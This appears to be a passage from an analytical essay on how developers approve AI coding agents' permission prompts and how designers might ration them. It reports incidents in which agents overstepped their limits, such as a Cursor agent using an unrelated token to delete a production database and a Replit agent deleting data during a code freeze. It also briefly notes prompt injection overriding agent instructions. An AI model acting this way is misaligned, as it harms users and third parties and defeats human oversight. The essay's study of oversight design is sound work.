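The experiment tested how people review finished code, not how they respond to permission prompts. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, whereas people usually spend seconds on a prompt. The defects were also programming errors, not harmful actions. The detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous commands people would stop. The gap between feeling careful and catching the problem seems more likely to apply to prompts too.

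### What an approval reveals

Salerno and colleagues warn against letting a product learn from past approvals which prompts to stop showing, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a considered preference. They base this warning on a survey and on interviews with 18 practitioners. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided to just test the result and ship it, without reading any of it.

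The developer with the deadline made a choice, possibly a good one, but only for that afternoon. A tool that turned it into an allow rule would also apply it on days when the developer had plenty of time to read the prompts. Approvals from someone who has stopped caring are even less informative, because that person might object to some of the actions if they noticed them.

The survey also contains evidence that people weigh risks. Of the respondents, 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 67.3% were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. In an isolated environment, where mistakes do less damage, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission. Another question found that 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator access. These rules are sensible because each responds to how likely or serious the harm would be.

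However, users who have such rules may not always apply them. A user has to notice that a request is unexpected before deciding to look at it more closely, and habituation makes noticing less likely. A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher.

A high approval rate therefore supports Herley's inference from behaviour to judgment only if users noticed what they were approving and had a roughly accurate idea of the risk. Otherwise, their behaviour is no evidence that ignoring the prompt was rational, though ignoring it may still have been the better choice.

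### When a habit is a sensible policy

Herley's defenders can also argue that a habit may itself be rational. Habituation lets people and animals save their energy for signals that matter. According to Temple University (2017), Brock Kirwan, one of the neuroscientists behind the warning experiments, concluded that habituation isn't necessarily bad, since the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything, although it can have serious consequences for security.

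The argument is especially strong for small, frequent decisions. Deciding whether a prompt deserves five seconds of reading could easily take five seconds, so deciding each time might save no time. It is better to settle on a policy once and follow it automatically. A developer who always reads prompts that mention deletion or passwords, and always approves test runs without reading the prompt, is acting out of habit but may also be doing what a careful calculation would recommend.

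Such a habit works only as long as it suits the prompts. Suppose a developer learns to approve everything on a hobby project with good backups, then starts work on a system connected to a live customer database. The prompts look the same, but a mistake could now do thousands of times more harm. Someone following a sensible policy would notice the change and start reading, but someone who has habituated may not. The Batman experiment suggests that their inattention will carry over to new prompts that resemble the old ones.

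### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the risk, telling users about the change and measuring whether they examine prompts more closely. For example, researchers could tell some users that an agent is working on a disposable copy of their files and others that it is working on the originals. They could also vary how many prompts are harmful and announce the figure, or change only the look of the prompt. The three accounts predict different results:

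| Change | User who weighs costs | Habituated user | User who trusts the agent too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| User learns that harmful prompts are more common | Reads more | Changes little | Reads more, if they believe it |
| User learns that a mistake would do more damage | Reads more | Changes little | Changes little, because they don't expect a mistake |
| Prompt looks different but the risk is the same | Does not change | Reads more | Does not change |

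Real users probably combine these types, and the existing experiments support more than one explanation. In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the reward was larger, as we would expect if they weigh effort against reward. In the app-store experiment, students became careless even though they knew which permissions to refuse. Changing the warning's appearance helped, which is consistent with habituation.

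The programming experiment offers some evidence that information can correct misplaced trust. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, began to look for traps after learning that one had failed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without the feedback.

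## The view that ignoring prompts is rational for the user but costly for others

A developer who clicks through prompts keeps all the time this saves, but if the agent then deletes company records, most of the loss may fall on the employer, its customers and the colleagues who have to repair the damage. Economists call a loss that one person's choice imposes on others an externality. Ignoring prompts can therefore be rational for the user and still happen too often for everyone else's good.

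### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a salaried developer with a fixed amount of work sees 12,000 prompts a year. Reading a prompt takes six seconds longer than clicking through it, so reading them all adds 20 hours to the developer's working year. Two of the 12,000 actions are harmful. Reading raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points, so it prevents one harmful action a year on average.

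Each harmful action that goes ahead costs the firm $5,000 and costs the developer four hours of unpaid repair work. If an hour of the developer's time is worth $60, skipping has these effects over a year:

| | Developer | Firm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time saved | +$1,200 | $0 | +$1,200 |
| Extra harm | −$240 | −$5,000 | −$5,240 |
| Result | +$960 | −$5,000 | −$4,040 |

The developer gains $960 worth of time and the firm loses $5,000. If the firm paid for the reading time itself, it would spend $1,200 to avoid a $5,000 loss, so it would still want the developer to read the prompts.

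The developer's side of Herley's inequality now has an extra term. Reading is worthwhile for the user only if

time spent reading < base rate × gain in catch rate × harm × user's share of the harm

In the example the developer's share is about 5%. It would have to be about 23% before reading paid.

An externality does not by itself show that people should read more. If each harmful action cost the firm $500 instead of $5,000, clicking through would save $1,200 and do $740 of harm in total. The firm would still lose money, but clicking through would be better overall.

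### How this differs from Herley's case

The externalities in Herley's paper are mostly harms that others impose on users, rather than harms that users impose on others. His first example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, the recipients lost about $28,000 worth of time. He thought security advice wasted people's time in the same way.

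Banks absorbed almost all the money lost to fraud, and Herley thought that indirect costs were a bigger threat than those losses for them too. He estimated phishing losses across the country at $60 million, while helping a tenth of Wells Fargo's customers reset their passwords would cost $48 million at $10 a call.

His argument did not depend on the banks paying, because he counted everyone's losses. Ignoring the advice was therefore better for society as well as for users. With agents, the total harm from ignoring prompts may be large enough to justify reading them, while the user's share of that harm is too small to.

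The rules on who pays also differ. Regulation E, a US rule, limits a bank customer's liability even if the customer carelessly wrote a PIN on the card. But it covers only money transfers, so it would not protect a user whose agent deleted a database.

The harm that ignoring an agent's prompts can do to others is not entirely new. Careless computer users also harmed strangers in 2009, when criminals could link hijacked home computers into a network called a botnet and use it to send spam or flood websites with traffic. Herley lists botnets among the threats, but his calculations for passwords, phishing and certificates leave out this harm.

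### Three deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed that website and DataTalks.Club through one setup in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that sharing a setup saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

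He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of what already existed and began to create everything again. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. By the time he noticed, the agent was already creating them, because he had turned off the permission prompts.

Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. While it did so, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and did not notice when the agent unpacked it and put the real state file in place. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. He thought this made sense and let it run. The command deleted the course platform and its database.

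A prompt would probably have helped at the first step, where the plan looked wrong and he needed a moment to think. It is less clear whether one would have helped at the second, because he had read the agent's proposal and agreed with it, and the command looks the same whichever state file is in the folder.

The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Its automatic backups disappeared with it, but AWS had a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored everything 24 hours after the deletion. He paid about 10% more for AWS because he upgraded to get faster support, and students lost access for a day. He wrote that without AWS's copy, the loss would have been permanent for the older courses.

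The harm to outsiders was greater in an April 2026 incident. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. An agent in the code editor Cursor was working in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups.

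Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Crane does not say whether Cursor's own permission prompts were on, so this case cannot show that anyone ignored one.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane said on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and recovered the data within 30 minutes.

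In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS recovered all its data and admits that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to grant more access than the job required. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours. Neither the recovery nor this change undid the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday, and those firms had no say in which agent PocketOS used or what it could access.

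In an earlier case, in July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to block changes to live systems. By Lemkin's account, nobody had authorised the deletion, so he had not approved a prompt carelessly. He recovered the data. Replit's chief executive offered a refund and, according to NDTV, said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

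All three people in these cases had founded the organisations whose data disappeared, so each had a lot to lose. Grigorev turned off the prompts anyway. The fact that others bear part of the loss therefore cannot fully explain why people ignore prompts. But founders are free to publish their mistakes, while employees often are not, so the public record probably underrepresents cases where the user had little to lose.

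Backups or hidden copies rescued the data each time, but they don't help when an agent exposes data instead of deleting it. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes an agent at Meta that gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval. For about two hours, employees could see sensitive company and user data they should not have had access to, and the affected users had no part in the decision.

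### Who takes the blame

Vendors' documents put much of the risk on the user. Cursor describes the setting that turns off all its prompts as "You accept the risk and want zero prompts", and Claude Code asks users to accept responsibility before they enter bypass mode. Under their terms of use, software vendors also commonly supply the product "as is" and limit their liability, often to roughly what the customer has paid. That would cover very little of the value of a lost database, although consumer law can override such limits in some places.

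These terms bind the user who accepts them. The car-rental firms in the PocketOS case were not using Cursor, so an agreement between Cursor and PocketOS would not determine what anyone owed them.

An employer can take the choice away from its staff. In Cursor, for example, team settings control which approval modes members can use. This makes sense in the worked example, because the firm suffers the $5,000 loss and also benefits when work gets done quickly, so it has better reasons than the developer to weigh one against the other. It has less reason to protect its customers, unless a contract or a court would make it pay for their losses. Its settings also apply only to its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls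 can reach.

People may also blame the user for more than the user could control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

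An outage at Amazon in December 2025 may be an example. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI, and that only one service in one of its 39 regions was affected. It told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

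Amazon has a point, since a person typing commands with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an engineer having too much access is also a sign that the company's controls failed. Amazon responded with an organisational change, requiring peer review for access to live systems. A senior employee quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* called such outages "entirely foreseeable".

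Grigorev fits Elish's description less well. He wrote that the incident was his fault, and he had made several of the decisions that led to it, including turning off the prompts.

AI agents are sometimes blamed on weak evidence. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a Swedish production company lost the finished episodes of a reality series. The agent's role remains disputed. A newspaper's sources blamed the agent, which had access to the server, while the broadcaster's programme director blamed human error and a failed backup.

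### Does a prompt mainly protect the vendor?

Anthropic itself thinks many users approve permission prompts by reflex. If hardly anyone reads a prompt, Elish's idea suggests that its main effect may be to create a record that the user agreed, which the vendor can point to when something goes wrong.

Vendors can reply that users want this control and know things the vendor does not, such as whether a folder is disposable or a database is live. Amazon argued similarly that Kiro "puts developers in control". Vendors also say that approval is only one of several protections. Microsoft (2025) describes a Windows feature that runs agents in a contained workspace, under an account separate from the user's, where the user can authorise their actions, watch them and take over. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* also warns that malicious text in a document can override an agent's instructions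 and make it leak data or install malware.

Vendors' actions support part of this reply. Anthropic replaced prompts by making auto mode the default in Claude Code, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted them only as legal cover. Railway and Replit changed their systems so that one mistake would do less damage. But fewer interruptions and fewer disasters are also good for business, so these changes do not prove that the vendors are willing to pay for harm.

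How much a user should be blamed for approving an action depends on what they could have known and done. Someone who approves a command that plainly deletes a live database had a fair chance to stop it, unlike someone who sees only "Allow this action?" before approving. Whether the approval also shifts legal liability depends on the contract and the country.

Making vendors pay for more of the losses would give them a stronger reason to limit what agents can damage. But it would give users less reason to read the prompts, just as bank refunds gave the users Herley describes less reason to check web addresses. Vendors might respond by raising prices or adding more prompts.

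### What EU law requires of human oversight

Clicking to approve a prompt would probably not be enough to meet the standard for human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. That standard applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk just because it runs commands and edits files, so Article 14 does not generally govern the prompts developers see.

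For high-risk systems, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
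- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore spreads responsibility for oversight across the provider and the employer, instead of leaving it all to the person approving the prompts.

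These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the students in the app-store experiment knew the risks and still became careless. The Article 14 requirement that people be able to reverse or stop what a system does may be more useful, because it can still limit the damage after a reviewer has missed something. Article 14 does not specify who pays for the damage if these safeguards fail.

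### What would settle the question

The argument from externalities depends on how losses from agent errors are split among users, employers, customers and vendors, and news stories rarely give those figures. A useful incident report would list what each party lost, including hours of repair work, and any refunds or insurance payments. Enough such reports, including some from employees at large firms, would show whether the developer's 5% share in the worked example is realistic.

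It also matters whether people review more carefully when the losses are their own. A larger bonus made people more careful in the maze study, but their mistakes never cost anyone else money. A better test would ask people to approve an agent's actions and vary who paid for a harmful one: the reviewer, a colleague or the organisers of the study. The prompts, the risk and the size of the loss would stay the same.

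If people read more when they bore the losses themselves, the sharing of losses between users and others would help explain why they approve prompts without reading them, and employers could reduce this by holding reviewers responsible for some of the harm. If people read equally little no matter who bore the losses, habituation or misplaced trust would be a better explanation, and holding reviewers liable would punish them without making them more careful.

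## The view that designers should ration prompts

Making reviewers pay for harm does little to help someone who gets 200 prompts a day and has time to read 30. Supporters of rationing blame agent designers for treating the user's attention as if it were unlimited.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 15 had users approve individual actions and none used risk-adaptive screening, which saves prompts for the more dangerous actions. The paper concludes that people should stay involved in these decisions, but that their current role is badly designed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes oversight as dividing a finite resource, so every prompt about a harmless action leaves less attention for a dangerous one.

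### The allocation rule

If attention is limited, a designer should use it where it prevents the most harm. For each kind of action,

loss averted per second = (base rate × gain in catch rate × harm) ÷ seconds of review

The designer ranks the kinds of action by this figure and assigns prompts from the top of the list down until the attention budget runs out. This allocation rule compares reading one prompt with reading another, whereas Herley's inequality compares reading a prompt with everything else the user could do with the time.

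Suppose a developer's agents propose 200 actions a day, and the developer has five minutes for careful review, enough for 30 reviews of ten seconds each. Suppose also that a review raises the chance of stopping a harmful action by 50 percentage points, whatever the action. A tracked file is one under version control, so the developer can restore old versions of it.

| Action | Times a day | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Loss averted per second | Reviews |
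|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a production table | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $1.00 | 1 |
| Email a customer | 9 | 1 in 100 | $200 | 10 cents | 9 |
| Install a package | 25 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 5 cents | 20 |
| Run the tests | 65 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | 0.05 cents | 0 |
| Edit a tracked file | 100 | 1 in 500 | $1 | 0.01 cents | 0 |

These 30 reviews prevent $29 of expected loss a day. Reading all 200 prompts with the same care would prevent about $32 but take 33 minutes. A developer who gets all 200 prompts and reads 30 of them at random prevents less than $5.

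Edits are twice as likely to go wrong as table deletions and 100 times as common. They still come last in priority for a prompt, because undoing a bad one takes only a dollar's worth of time.

The length of a review matters too. If checking a package properly takes a minute, the check prevents less than one cent of loss per second. The user then has time in the five minutes to review the table, the nine emails and only three packages.

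Actions arrive one at a time, so a real system cannot rank a whole day's actions in advance, but it can use a cut-off based on earlier days. In the example, the cut-off is 5 cents per second, so the agent always asks about emails and table deletions, never asks about tests and edits, and asks about four packages in five.

Even with rationing, most prompts are false alarms. In the example, the share of prompted actions that are harmful rises from about 1 in 620 to 1 in 270, so the developer sees a harmful one roughly every nine days. That may still be rare enough for habituation to set in. The $29 figure also depends on the developer reading all 30 prompts carefully, which fewer prompts do not guarantee. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people with fewer prompts blocked less overreach.

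### When an agent should ask

An agent could also decide for itself when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the point at which it should. Suppose the agent has a probability p of being right. If it asks, a person spends time worth L on the answer. If it acts and is wrong, the mistake costs W, and if it acts and is right there is no cost. Acting therefore costs (1 − p) × W on average. Asking is cheaper when L is less than that, which means when

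p < 1 − L/W

If a mistake costs the user four times as much as answering a prompt, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. In the example with 200 actions, answering a prompt takes ten seconds of the developer's time, worth about 17 cents at $60 an hour. The agent should then edit a tracked file without asking if it is at least 83% sure it is right, but delete the $20,000 table without asking only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 120,000.

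This is Herley's inequality, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake. If a review stops only half of all mistakes, asking is worth half as much, and the figure for the table becomes 1 in 60,000. If the reviewer's attention is tightly limited, L should be 50 cents instead of 17, because the ten seconds spent on one prompt could have averted 50 cents of loss on a package.

An agent can apply this threshold only if it can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any consistent bias in this estimate makes the result worse. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points behaves as if the threshold were five points lower, so it acts in cases where it should ask.

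One study tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. In most runs, the model also saw a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that type.

The models differed widely in caution. GPT-5-mini handed off half its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, so it often acted when its odds of being right were little better than even. GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, reached that point at 91%. For two other models, that point was estimated to be above 100%, which means they would hand off most decisions even when certain to be right. In 66% of the combinations of model and case type, the model overestimated its own accuracy.

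DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then scored decisions against the 75% threshold. A small Qwen model chose correctly 62% of the time and GPT-5-mini 65%. The test was harsh because the researchers had not yet told either model the penalty for a mistake. When they did, and also let the models reason for longer, the figures rose to 79% and 87%.

Fine-tuning the Qwen model to work through the calculation brought its score close to 100%, even on a type of task it had not trained on. Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy figure it had made up.

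All eight models are weaker than today's leading ones, which may be better at judging themselves. The harder problem is that dangerous actions require an agent to estimate its chance of error very precisely. The highest cost ratio in the experiment was 50, which requires an agent to know whether it is 98% sure. For the production table the ratio is 120,000, and an agent would have to tell a 1 in 100,000 chance of error from a 1 in 200,000 chance. A fixed rule that the agent always asks is safer for such actions.

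### Why asking about everything can let more harm through

The allocation rule treats the thirtieth review of the day as no worse than the first. Turan drops that assumption and simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The simulation uses 125 coding-agent actions, mostly hard cases, that Turan labelled by hand. An AI guard gives each action a risk score, lets it run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to the reviewer.

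The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds a certain capacity. Each review after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the floor at the 65th review.

Dangerous actions can now get through either because the guard escalates too few actions and lets dangerous ones run, or because it escalates so many harmless ones that the reviewer is tired before the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25, the least harm gets through when the guard escalates 64% of actions. The guard and reviewer together then miss 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the guard escalates everything. With a capacity of 50, the best rate is 72%, and they miss 22%, compared with 39% when the guard escalates everything.

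Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to real reviewers, and says that the result follows from it. The simulation shows that a system that asks for permission more often can be less safe if people tire in roughly this way, but it can't show that they do. It also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, so real people would probably miss more.

The 64% is not a target for real systems either, because Turan labeled two-thirds of the actions (83 of 125) as needing approval or blocking. Where nearly all actions are safe, escalating 64% of them would mostly tire the reviewer, and the best rate would probably be far lower.

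### Budgets for questions

The simplest way to ration interruptions is to cap them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested caps on the questions agents ask to learn what a user wants, such as which size to order. Eight models handled customer-service tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked.

Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on users with a score called attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent didn't need to ask it. An AI judge rates both. Human annotators also compared conversations that had the same number of questions. When they found one more tiring than the other, their choice matched the score in 75% of cases.

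Without a cap, the agents asked about 2.8 questions per session and earned 49.4 points out of 100 for completing tasks. Budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Points lost | Share kept of what asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

A budget of one question gives up half of the improvement that questions bring. The loss looks small in points partly because agents can do much of the work without asking anything.

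A firm cap also worked better than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13% under the same budget, mostly by removing questions that were not worth asking.

How well a model chose its questions mattered more than how many it asked. On telecom support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

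A cap on permission prompts would be riskier than a cap on clarifying questions. An agent that runs out of clarifying questions guesses, and the worst result is usually a poor answer, but one that runs out of permission prompts must either run a possibly harmful action unreviewed or stop work. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by exempting confirmations that company policy requires. A cap on permission prompts would need a similar exemption for the most dangerous actions.

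One person may also supervise several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of the task. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

They prove that no score based on each task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't there. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. A third task, C, is the least urgent, but only the person can resolve it. With C added, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C.

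This limits the allocation rule, which scores each action separately, but the loss is small when there are few tasks. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other. It saved 18% to 31% compared with three simple rules, such as always asking. Compared with a policy that valued each task separately, it saved only 1.1% on average with three or four tasks, but 12.1% with 48 tasks.

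They also show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention. They model missing information and delay, and assume that every answer is correct, so their results don't cover a tired person approving a harmful action.

### Approving plans instead of steps

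Designers can also make each review cover more, for example by having users approve a plan. One approval can replace a dozen prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read many of them.

The weakness is that a plan describes actions in words. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested an assistant that writes a step-by-step plan and only later turns each step into a specific command to a program. A user who approves "clear out old build files" has not seen which folder the agent will delete. The study's interface therefore also let users check or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, which brings back the interruptions. A compromise would be to prompt again only when an action goes beyond the approved plan, but the system would have to recognise when that happens.

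### Showing what an action will do

A clearer prompt can raise the catch rate, but it may take longer to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal the problem.

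Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

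The last display shows the reviewer that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and it includes the user's original restriction. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero.

In five minutes, a reviewer could get through 18 short descriptions or nine consequence displays. If all those actions were harmful, the reviewer would stop about eight with the short descriptions and about seven with the consequence displays. So consequence displays don't save attention when there are many equally dangerous actions to check. But if a designer has already cut the list to the nine most dangerous actions, the reviewer would stop about seven with consequence displays and only about four with short descriptions. Consequence displays therefore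 make the most sense after rationing.

Developers in the middle of other work would probably catch fewer unsafe actions than the volunteers did, because the volunteers knew that their job was to review and half the actions they saw were unsafe.

### Showing whether an action can be undone

How much a harmful action costs the user depends on whether the action can be reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-tier design built on this idea. Routine, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions trigger a notification and give the user a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds. High-risk or irreversible actions require approval before they run.

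The middle tier lets the agent keep working, but it protects only users who see the notification in time. The guide also suggests learning the tiers from users' behaviour, so that someone who always approves web searches stops getting prompts for them. That is reasonable for searches, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may only show fatigue.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how far a user can reverse their effects. The lowest class covers reading, and the highest covers sending content to outsiders, because deleting a message does not make people forget it. They count an action as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's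 later work.

In a replay of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, a system based on these classes would have requested approval 1,904 times. That is nine more requests than under a simple rule that treats reading and writing differently, so the classes did not reduce interruptions.

The system may be better than the simple rule at choosing which actions need a permission prompt. In 29 runs where an outside attack had led the agent to a harmful action, the system would have asked the user about all 29 actions, and the simple rule would have asked about 18. But the 11 extra cases all depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible data leak, and the agents in these recordings were never actually refused permission.

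### Approvals limited in scope

An allow rule removes future prompts but often permits too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which lets the user choose how much each approval covers. When an agent wants to search a file, the user can approve that file, its folder or a larger part of the project. Later searches inside the approved area run without a prompt, and anything outside it triggers a new prompt. Users can also set firm limits in plain language, such as "never access files outside /project/".

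Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts in a study with 16 participants. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, apparently because ConLeash's limits made that choice feel safer. As a result, 41.9% of the agent's tool calls needed no new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

The ConLeash study also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. In one, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Of 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, ConLeash detected 278, while a normal "always allow" setting for the whole tool detected none. That comes to about six prompts per session, which is manageable. However, a call can go beyond an earlier approval without doing harm, so many of those prompts may have been false alarms. Sixteen people are also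 too few to show that limited approvals prevent more accidents.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that "always allow" choices keep widening what an agent may do and that current systems have no systematic way to narrow it again. ConLeash makes each expansion smaller, but a user who keeps choosing the largest option will still end up granting the same broad access.

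### Predicting what the user would choose

A system could also answer prompts for users when it can predict their answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data they would let an imaginary assistant share in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. Their model then predicted each person's other choices from that person's past answers and those of similar people.

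The model was right 85.1% of the time, and it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. When it answered only if it was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, but this covered only 25.9% of requests. The user would still face about three-quarters of the prompts.

The requests it leaves may also be the ones that matter most. People agreed about sharing music and hobbies but disagreed strongly about sharing account credentials, passport documents and bank details. Other people's answers are therefore least useful for the requests where a mistake would do the most damage.

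A system that correctly predicts users' decisions can also repeat their bad ones. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and a system that learns from those answers will share it too.

### Do designers know which actions are risky?

All these designs require someone to decide in advance which actions should trigger a prompt. Critics can object that people disagree about this. Turan had three reviewers label the same 125 actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

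These three reviewers were AI personas instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules, so some of their disagreement came from the instructions. Their disagreement is weak evidence of how much real people would disagree.

People agree much more about what an action does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three human annotators labelled 120 tools by type of action (such as deleting or spending), whether the tool handled sensitive data, and whether it affected anyone else. Their agreement was between 0.88 and 0.89 on similar scales. A designer could therefore base prompts on these facts and let each user decide how much risk to accept.

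Whether an action is reversible seems harder to settle. When Sufi reviewed the draft labels in *Can You Undo It?*, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Some disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery, or whether outsiders might already have seen the change. Tool makers' labels are not a simple substitute, since they differed from the draft on 118 of 481 tools.

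The allocation rule needs only a rough ranking, as long as designers recognise the few actions that could be disastrous. If the designer in the invented example confused two medium risks and put packages above emails, the 30 reviews would avert $26.50 a day instead of $29. Putting the table deletion at the bottom would reduce the figure to $19.50.

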